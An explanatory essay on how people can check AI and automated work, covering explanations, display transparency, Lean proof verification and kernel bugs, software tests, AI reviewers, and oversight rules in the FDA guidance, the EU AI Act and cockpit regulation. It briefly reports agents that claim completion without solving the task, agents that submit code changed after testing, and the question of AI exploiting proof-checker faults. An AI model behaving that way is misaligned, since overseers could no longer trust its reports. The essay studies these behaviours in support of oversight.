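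Suppose a person gets 50% of questions right and an AI gets 80%. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person can accept those and work on the rest alone. Together they get 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%. If the person can't tell which answers are correct and accepts them all, the result stays at 80%.

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. The example leaves out the time that checking takes. Someone who had to read ten explanations to find one correct answer might prefer to work alone.

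Two of their examples show why similar explanations can differ in value. In the first, an AI states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects. The praise is in the review and may be why the AI gave that answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the rest of the review to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

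An explanation can therefore describe an AI's reasoning accurately without helping anyone check its answer. It can also do harm. Fok and Weld cite research in which people trusted an AI more merely because it gave an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. An explanation the AI made up afterwards can still be useful if it gives the person something to check.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a list of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed checking in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

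The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after they were published, so knowing the results may have influenced their judgement. The studies also differed in their tasks, not only in their explanations. In several, people had to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, which no explanation can verify in advance. A better test would show the same people checkable and uncheckable explanations of the same answers.

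The maze experiments are closer to such a test, and they suggest that the argument should account for the effort of checking. Written directions made an answer checkable in principle, but they didn't help because they took too much effort to use. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. They suggest that an explanation showing most of a path through a maze might help because it leaves little to work out.

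They also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest. Showing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, but they expect that showing the shortest path to each would. This seems too optimistic, because a person could compare the three paths but would still have to trust that each was the shortest way to its exit. The cheapest fridge example has the same problem.

Some explanations help people spot mistakes but not confirm correct answers. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld accept this, but point out that an AI may be right for a bad reason, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch and saves no time. That is a good reply if the aim is to save time, but knowing which scans need a second look is still useful for avoiding a missed tumour or needless surgery.

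People may not check an explanation properly even when it is easy to check. The life-support readings were enough to show that the diagnosis was wrong, but students who had opened all of them still accepted it.

### Showing what the automation is doing

A display's transparency is how much it shows of what an automated system is doing, why, and what the system predicts will happen. Human-factors researchers have tested transparency in many settings, including experiments where people choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The basic display shows which vehicle the automation recommends, and more transparent displays add the reasons, the predicted outcome and the level of uncertainty.

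These additions usually make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, according to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. However, some studies found no benefit, or found that people made more mistakes because they agreed with the automation too readily. A more transparent display can contain more to read, but in most studies it either shortened decisions or did not change how long they took, perhaps because people had less to work out for themselves.

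*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested the effects of transparency and confidence information separately. More transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting more good advice would not have been enough to show this, because a display that merely persuaded people to agree would have the same effect. Telling them how confident the automation was didn't improve their accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested transparency and also a message, shown when people's trust seemed misplaced, that told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Transparency improved their accuracy, but the message did not.

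Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that the extra information improved people's decisions only when they also had a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most without one, because people would have to rely on it, and people did seem to study it more closely in that case. It may be easier to use such information to test a proposed answer than to find one.

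The evidence from nuclear power is more mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what automation such as controllers and safety interlocks was doing to individual parts of the plant. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate screens showed its past and current actions. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the results in more detail.

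| Experiments | Effect on accuracy | Effect on time | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Better | Faster correct decisions | Lower |
| Vehicles, Gegoff and colleagues | Better only with a recommendation | Faster | Lower |
| Nuclear plant, individual parts | Crews detected more problems | Faster responses | Lower |
| Nuclear plant, whole procedures | Crews detected fewer problems | No clear benefit | No difference |

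In the third nuclear experiment, crews with the extra screens also verified information about the plant less often, probably because they watched the automation's report of its actions instead of the plant. Without the extra screens, crews had to work out what was happening from temperatures, pressures and other measurements, which are evidence of whether the actions worked. This explanation is only a guess, because the third experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and the placement of the information.

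Fok and Weld's argument may explain part of the contrast. In one vehicle experiment described by van de Merwe and colleagues, people compared plans by travel time, search time and fuel use, so figures like these helped them check the recommendation. But in a nuclear plant, a list of the automation's actions doesn't establish that the plant responded as it should.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments and found a generally positive trend. Only two found a higher workload, so extra information seems less likely to overwhelm people than feared, at least for the displays tested. But 12 of the 17 used participants with no experience of the job, and some had very few participants.

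Statistical summaries of the research don't settle whether transparency helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, among reviews showing that transparency can improve accuracy. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that it improves performance on average. In an experiment with 24 people and a system that advised on maintenance, Rajabiyazdi also found no evidence that showing the reasons for the system's advice helped people use it better.

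Results can vary even within one type of task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants shown more information made decisions about uncrewed vehicles faster but not more accurately, although the researchers' experiments taken together show better accuracy with more transparency. When participants could choose, they selected the more transparent display on only 41% of missions, mostly those they found difficult. Having the choice didn't improve their decisions.

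An average across all these experiments may not mean much, because "more transparency" refers to different things in different experiments. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that researchers using the same model of transparency have put different information on their displays. It would be more useful to know whether each piece of added information would look different if the automation were wrong, and whether people could tell the difference.

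Experiments also need to distinguish better checking from greater agreement with the automation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told some participants in a simulated ship-steering task which factors an imperfect aid used for its advice. Those participants followed the advice more often and performed better. This helps if the aid is usually right, but it doesn't show that they became better at spotting bad advice.

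### How the three failures combine

Overseers cannot make up for completely missing information by being more careful. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the aircraft's developers had deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots.

Most displays include some of the necessary information, so all three failures can affect the same job. Suppose ten of the clerk's 200 ledger entries are wrong. Four have the wrong account code, which the screen doesn't show, and six have an amount that differs from the invoice. The clerk opens 80% of the invoices and notices 75% of the errors in those. On average, the clerk finds 6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3.6 of the ten errors.

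| Change to the screen | Errors it could expose | Invoices opened | Errors noticed in opened invoices | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 80% | 75% | 3.6 |
| Add the account codes, with the descriptions and rules needed to check them | 10 | 80% | 75% | 6.0 |
| Add the software's reason for each entry | 6 | 60% | 75% | 2.7 |
| Open every invoice automatically | 6 | 100% | 75% | 4.5 |

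Adding the codes works because the screen lacked that evidence. The software's reasons don't help here, because "the invoice total is £1,450" sounds equally sensible whether or not the software has misread the invoice. If reading the reasons leaves the clerk with less time to open invoices, the clerk finds fewer errors.

The last row is probably too optimistic. A clerk who didn't bother to open an invoice may not bother to read it when it opens automatically. The clerk would then still miss the error, and the company's records would show every invoice as opened.

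## How much can be left to automatic checks?

People can open every reading they need and still miss what it shows. A computer comparing £1,450 with £1,540 won't miss the difference, so it makes sense to automate any part of a check that follows fixed rules. Mathematicians have done this extensively.

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used one, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier results, the definitions, or a few basic assumptions called axioms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof.

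Someone who wants to know what a Lean proof has established can skip the argument, but still has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

### One line or 5,600

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Several mathematicians checked it for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took about a year to fix.

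Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, but people wrote only one line, the statement of the goal. Anthropic reports that a program then confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so a reader who trusts them has almost nothing left to inspect. The agents also defined many advanced objects, but a bad definition there can't change what the final theorem means, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

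Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had started a separate project to prove the theorem in Lean, to look at the result. The check required very little reading but a powerful computer. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recalls running out of memory while trying to compile the code. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

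The classification of finite simple groups leaves people much more to read. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a Lean version in 24 days, with about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many typos and other small errors.

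The statement has to define every group on the list, including 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no family. Mathlib lacks most of those, so Axiom took the definitions from Tau Ceti, a library that AI builds from human-audited plans. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. That is one line for every 7,700 lines of proof, but reading them at a minute a line would still take more than two working weeks. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

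Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. This reasoning is good, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too loose. If a definition covered extra groups, the theorem would claim less than it should and would still be provable.

Comparing the definitions with published ones may not show whether they are correct either. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes another effort to formalize the classification, found that mathematical sources define Suzuki 2-groups inconsistently. It also found a textbook theorem with a factor in the wrong place, so a faithful copy would have been wrong.

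### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number p greater than 1 for which every divisor d satisfies "d = 1 or d = p". Suppose someone types "d = 1 or d ≤ p" instead.

No divisor of a positive number is larger than the number itself, so every number above 1 now counts as prime. The conjecture becomes easy to prove, because any even number n greater than 2 is the sum of 2 and n − 2. For example, 10 = 2 + 8, and 8 now counts as prime. Lean would rightly accept this proof, and the theorem would still read "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes".

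A reader could discover the mistake by asking whether 9 is prime under this definition. Checking familiar cases like this takes less work than proving anything, but it requires someone who knows what the answers should be. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions are more likely than human ones to miss the intended meaning, though people tend to notice the errors quickly. That is more reassuring for primes than for a sporadic group that few people have studied.

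Sometimes the Lean statement is fine but doesn't match what people say about it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

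A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong. This matters to a student who wants to learn from the argument or a mathematician who wants to reuse one of its steps. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof.

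### Reading the axioms and trusting the kernel

The list of axioms takes seconds to read and can expose a serious problem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny Lean file that seems to prove the theorem. The file exploits a fault in how Lean extracted part of a text. For the same extraction, one method of calculation returned an empty text and another returned the whole text, so together they "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, but Lean's list of axioms for the proof had a fourth entry besides the standard three, which showed that the proof relied on the faulty method.

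A fault in the kernel is more serious, because the axioms may look normal. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer. The proof happened to get past the two programs because of different faults in each. Lean's developers released a kernel fix within an hour of the report that isolated the fault.

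Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, and knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that the first checker had accepted. But an AI system soon found several more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught them all. A second checker therefore helps, as long as people keep it up to date.

Lean now also comes with a checker that has its own proof of correctness. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that faults could remain in the software used to build and run the checker. Lean's official kernel also checked that proof, so the two checkers aren't completely independent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians ran the new checker on it. Breitner (2026), who created the checker, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having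 seen an AI agent exploit a fault in Lean without someone asking it to.

For most readers, a misleading statement is probably a bigger risk than a faulty kernel. After developers fix a kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with it automatically, but there is no automatic way to find out whether 5,600 lines of definitions mean what mathematicians intended. MIT (2026) lecture notes call this problem "specification risk" and leave it to humans to check.

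### What a passing test shows

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. If the ledger software enters £1,540 for an invoice with that total, the test passes, and the clerk knows that this version handles this invoice correctly.

Testing every possible input is usually impractical. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so at a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A proof can cover them all because it is derived from the rules the program follows.

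Programmers try to choose test inputs that represent the rest, but they can miss whole areas. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, examined the basic data structures of Clojure, a long-used programming language. In 3 million test operations, Clojure's main structure for looking up items always gave the same result as Java's. If the operations were a random sample of ordinary use, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in a million. Yamashita still found 17 unreported bugs in code around the main structures. One was in the code that handles two items with the same hash code, a number the program uses to find items. Two items rarely share a hash code, which may be why nobody had reported the bug.

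A pass also means little if the check ran on the wrong version or file. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends tying each result to the exact version of the code it applies to. Otherwise an agent could pass the tests, change the code again and submit an untested version. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* similarly warns mathematicians to make sure that Lean actually processed the file with the main theorem.

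An agent's statement that it has finished is much weaker evidence than a test. Jarmak describes an evaluation in which one AI model submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside check, solved the problem in only 44% of them.

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks from real projects, with tests that check whether an AI model has solved them. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had audited some of these tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. This can easily happen, for example when a test requires a particular error message that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI had concluded in February that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because tests rejected correct solutions and partly because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

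Even accurate tests leave out much of what matters in a software project. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues found that AI-written changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions. A change with 200 unnecessary lines can pass every test, but somebody has to read those lines now and maintain them later. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. Whether a maintainer would accept a change is a more useful question for an overseer than whether it passes the tests, but the answer is less definite because two careful maintainers may disagree about the same change.

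Wang and colleagues think tests are most useful when people write a requirement down once and reuse the test. For a ledger program that changes every month, the clerk could choose 50 old invoices, work out the right entries by hand and check every new version's output against them. The preparation would take an afternoon, and each later check would take almost no time.

### AI models that look for faults

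An AI model can also read finished work and report possible faults, including ones that no test covers. This can save an overseer from searching the whole work, since confirming a reported fault may require looking in only one place. Trail of Bits found the fault in how Lean handled text while using an AI model to review code. Anyone with the affected version could confirm it by running a few lines of code. Lean's developers had a first fix ready about 90 minutes after the report.

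Confirming a fault takes longer when there is no test to run. Bastounis and colleagues asked an AI model to compare part of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version. In about three minutes, the model reported that one step assumed four extra derivatives in the paper but five in Lean. To confirm this, someone who can read both versions has to check that the two passages concern the same step, and the researchers describe this manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Even a confirmed mismatch wouldn't make the theorem false.

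False alarms add to the work. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80% of the bad entries in the ledger but also 5% of the good ones.

| Bad entries among 200 | Bad entries flagged | Good entries flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 93% |

With ten bad entries, the clerk could check just the flagged entries in about 35 minutes, instead of spending almost seven hours on all 200, but two errors would get through. If the ledger software improved until only one entry was wrong, more than nine flags in ten would be false alarms, even though the reviewer was as accurate as before. A clerk who dismisses dozens of false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next real one.

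Even good suggestions can take up time, as when AI-written patches slowed code reviewers down. A company that adds an AI reviewer should therefore count the time staff spend on the AI's reports as well as the faults the AI finds.

Missed errors are harder to measure than false alarms because nobody reports them. Jarmak gives the example of a company where 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so one miss would change the reviewer's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. It works better to test the reviewer on 40 known defects, where one miss changes the rate by 2.5 points, and then account for how rare defects are when estimating how the reviewer will do in ordinary work.

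### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first misses two of ten errors, and the second independently has a one-in-five chance of missing each error, an average of 0.4 errors get past both. If the second has the same weaknesses as the first, both errors still get through. An AI model that reviews its own work can have the same problem. If it reads "total" as "subtotal" when entering Harlow's invoices, it may well do so again when checking them.

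Agreement between reviewers can hide this problem. Jarmak points out that two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time. In a less extreme case, two reviewers judge 100 items. Both approve 85, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other approves. They agree on 90 items overall, but on only 5 of the 15 that either of them rejects. Reviewers who each approved 90% of items at random would agree on 82 on average.

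Using a different AI model may help, but two models can share mistakes if they learned from similar material. It is safer to give the reviewer different evidence, such as the bank's record of a supplier's account instead of another copy of the invoice, or to add a different kind of check. In the Fermat project, AI agents usually checked whether one another's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them. They caught several false statements early, even though they all ran the same model. When they missed one, the result was mostly wasted time, because the kernel would not accept a proof of it. There is no such protection when the only check after an AI reviewer is a busy clerk.

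### What is left for the clerk

The company could use all three methods on its ledger, and each would leave the clerk something different to do.

| Method | What it could establish | What the clerk still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the program | The program makes exactly one entry for every number the mailroom issues | Decide whether that is the right rule, and make sure that every invoice gets a number |
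| Tests on old invoices | This version still handles those invoices correctly | Choose invoices that include refunds and other unusual cases, and work out the right entries |
| AI reviewer | Certain entries may be wrong | Check the flagged entries and a random sample of the rest |

A proof would be the best way to rule out skipped and repeated numbers, because it covers every month's invoices, not just the ones someone thought to test. It would help much less with poor scans. Proving that the software reads them correctly would require an exact definition of which patterns of dots mean £1,540, and nobody has one that covers every smudge and typeface. Tests and an AI reviewer can find some of the misread amounts, but the clerk still has to look at the invoices to find the rest.

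## What should an interface for checking provide?

Some interfaces for checking automated work must meet legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act and American rules for medical software and cockpits all aim to let people check what a machine is doing, but they differ widely in how much they specify about the information those people should see.

### What the law requires

In the United States, software that recommends treatments to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Congress set in 2016. One is that its maker must intend it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to meet this test in guidance from January 2026. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the software or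 its labelling provide:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the information it needs about a patient, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything that is unknown, such as missing or corrupted inputs

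The first three items are the same for every patient, so they can't establish that a particular recommendation is right. They can show that the software doesn't suit a patient, for example if the developers tested it only on adults and the patient is a child. Most of the evidence about an individual recommendation has to come from the last item. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the medical guidelines, and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

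Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the test whatever it displays, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. This fits Bainbridge's view that people are less effective under time pressure. However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

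The FDA's list is the most specific of the three but also the easiest to avoid. The guidance isn't binding, and a company that wants to show doctors less can apply to sell its software as a regulated device.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their abilities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. The article doesn't specify what information a screen must display.

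Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may do little to prevent it. Many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment followed a wrong diagnosis even though they knew the aid could fail.

When an AI system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But the article doesn't specify what the two people should see. If both look at the same blurred photograph, the second check may add very little.

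These rules do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A technical standard may eventually supply the missing detail. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is a draft of the European standard on human oversight and was open for public comment until October 2026.

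The American cockpit rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, gives designers a way to list the information a crew needs, though it doesn't contain such a list either. It requires manufacturers to provide the information "necessary to accomplish the defined tasks" (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*). The information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and as easy to reach as the task's urgency demands. The equipment must also behave predictably and help the crew deal with their own mistakes.

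*AC 25.1302-1* (2013), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers can show that cockpit equipment complies with its rules. They identify the tasks each piece of equipment is used for, then show that the controls and information are adequate for each task. Claiming that a new display will "enhance situation awareness" isn't enough. Too much precision can make a display harder to read. The crew must be able to tell what a system is doing and why, but they don't need to see its computer code.

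For example, when air traffic control gives a crew a new altitude, the crew needs to know which autopilot mode is active, which ways of reaching the altitude are available, how to select one, and how to tell whether the aircraft is responding as expected. A designer who worked through that list would have good reason to display the hidden reference altitude that surprised the pilot in the earlier example.

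A company that used this method for office work would have to list "find duplicate entries" among the clerk's tasks, and would then notice that nothing on the screen helps with it.

### Requirements, assumptions and gaps

A list of requirements and assumptions breaks a plausible-looking result into claims that somebody can check. A checklist did best in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of displays, though that evidence is weak. It would be safer to show what the software found for each requirement and let the overseer decide whether to tick it than to show green ticks that repeat the agent's own account.

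The items also need to be specific. "This is a repair, because it restores existing equipment and costs less than £500" gives the clerk two facts to compare with the invoice, while "The account code is correct" leaves the clerk to work out what to check. The interface should show assumptions most prominently, since the overseer might never think to ask about them. If a Canadian supplier's invoice is for "$900" and the software assumed US dollars, the clerk should see that assumption beside the amount.

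A screen should also show what the software looked for and didn't find. If a medical record shows no allergies, the patient may have none, or the software may have failed to open the allergy list. A doctor can't tell which unless the screen distinguishes "none" from "not found". In another of the FDA's examples, software uses the number of steps a lung patient takes each day to suggest follow-up care. It shows the doctor how many days of data are missing and whether the daily counts vary a lot, either of which could make the suggestion unreliable.

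The screen should mark missing information only if finding it could change the clerk's decision. Many invoices, for example, have no purchase order number because the company never issued one, and a clerk who saw a warning on each one would soon start ignoring warnings.

Software can mark only the gaps it detects. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over to a person in unusual situations. One of its examples is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so a driver waiting for a warning would not have received one.

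### The source beside the result

If the source is next to the result, the overseer doesn't have to search for it or remember a number while switching screens. In the earlier experiment with basketball summaries, links to the source data saved time but didn't help people find more errors.

A clerk checking a ledger entry needs to see the original image of the invoice beside it. If the software displays its own transcription instead, a misread amount will appear in both places and the two will match.

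Even the original image can mislead if the software chooses which part to show. Suppose the software enters the subtotal of £1,200 on one of Harlow's invoices instead of the total of £1,440. If it enlarges only the number it used, the clerk sees £1,200 in both the ledger and the invoice, and approves the entry. The image should therefore include the whole box with the subtotal, tax and total. This uses more of the screen and adds a few seconds to the check, but without it the clerk can't catch this error by comparing the two.

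### Judging the case before seeing the answer

The order of information can matter as much as its content. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. The EDPS cites the study as evidence that automation influences human judgement even when a person makes the final decision.

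A screen could show the case first and reveal the machine's answer only when the overseer asks for it. This adds only one click, but an overseer in a hurry can click without considering the case. A stricter design makes overseers record their own judgement before they see the answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three interface designs in *To Trust or to Think*. In the study, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong answers than displays that gave the answer and an explanation immediately. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited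 most.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task, though that may be because radiologists have to study the X-ray anyway.

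Committing to a judgement before seeing the software's answer helps only if the person goes back to the rules when the two disagree. Suppose the software chooses the right account code for 190 of 200 invoices, a clerk working alone would get 170 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, only the clerk will be right on 8.5 invoices, and only the software on 28.5. A clerk who always sticks to the first judgement ends up with 30 wrong codes, three times as many as the software alone. If the clerk instead goes back to the coding rules and settles nine out of ten of those 37 cases correctly, only about five codes are wrong at the end.

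The clerk would also have to choose all 200 codes, which is part of the job the company wanted to automate. It makes more sense to require a first judgement only for a random sample and for entries where a mistake would be expensive.

### Stopping for confirmation

When an agent works through a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task has 12 steps of five minutes each, and the agent goes wrong in step 3. If the overseer checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat ten steps, which takes 50 minutes. With extra checks after steps 4 and 8, it has to repeat only two, which takes ten minutes. If each extra check takes two minutes, the overseer spends four minutes to save the agent 40. The extra checks are worthwhile if mistakes like this happen in more than one task in ten, assuming the agent's time and the overseer's are equally valuable.

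*When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses a more detailed version of this calculation to decide where an agent should stop. In an experiment with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, stopping at the calculated points shortened tasks by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

An agent should always stop before an action that nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer, even if mistakes are rare. A message that reads only "Continue?" gives the overseer nothing to check, so before a payment the screen should show the amount, the recipient's account and whether the account details have changed since the last payment.

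Too many confirmation steps and other safeguards can also be dangerous. The FAA accepts switch guards and confirmation steps as ways to prevent errors, but it doesn't want so many on the engine shutdown controls that a crew can't shut down an engine in time. It also recognises that frequent false alarms can lead a crew to dismiss a valid one. Similarly, an office worker who has clicked "Continue" 50 times in a day will probably click it again without reading.

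### Correcting mistakes on the spot

An overseer who finds an error should be able to fix it without leaving the screen or restarting the task, as HANSEL allows. This reduces the cost of correction in Huang and colleagues' formula and may make people more willing to report small errors.

Correcting the cause of an error can save more time than correcting each result. If the software reads Harlow's subtotals as totals, the clerk could mark the right number on one invoice and have the software apply the correction to every other Harlow invoice. A mistaken correction would spread too, so the software should list the entries that would change before applying it, and the clerk should be able to undo it afterwards. The FAA gives undo functions and cancel buttons as examples of design changes it expects from the cockpit rule.

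### Work that people can bear to do

A screen with all the right information is still only useful if someone is willing to use it for hours. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. An AI model had graded 82 student answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

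Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One complained that "you still had to read everything". Others felt useless, bored or tired. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI had failed unfairly, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group.

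In a second session, the groups designed paper versions of the screen they would have liked. They wanted to understand their role and the AI, do something meaningful, and have contact with other people. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so they could start with the most important. Some added confidence scores or reminders to take a break. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with other tutors.

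Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged regrading every answer. This suits an overseer who is supposed to check only a sample, but it would suit the clerk poorly, who has to approve each payment. Without the button, an unopened answer also looks the same as a checked one. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them, which would help overseers check without interruption but lose some of the advantage of correcting mistakes immediately.

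Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve points for designers to consider, such as giving overseers a variety of work and letting them decide what to review first. The points are plausible, but they come from 12 people, and nobody measured how many wrong grades the participants caught or tested the paper designs. Features that people like can also make their checking less accurate. Some participants wanted an AI that behaved like a friendly colleague, which the researchers warn may increase bias. Others preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun, and those answers may not be the ones with mistakes.

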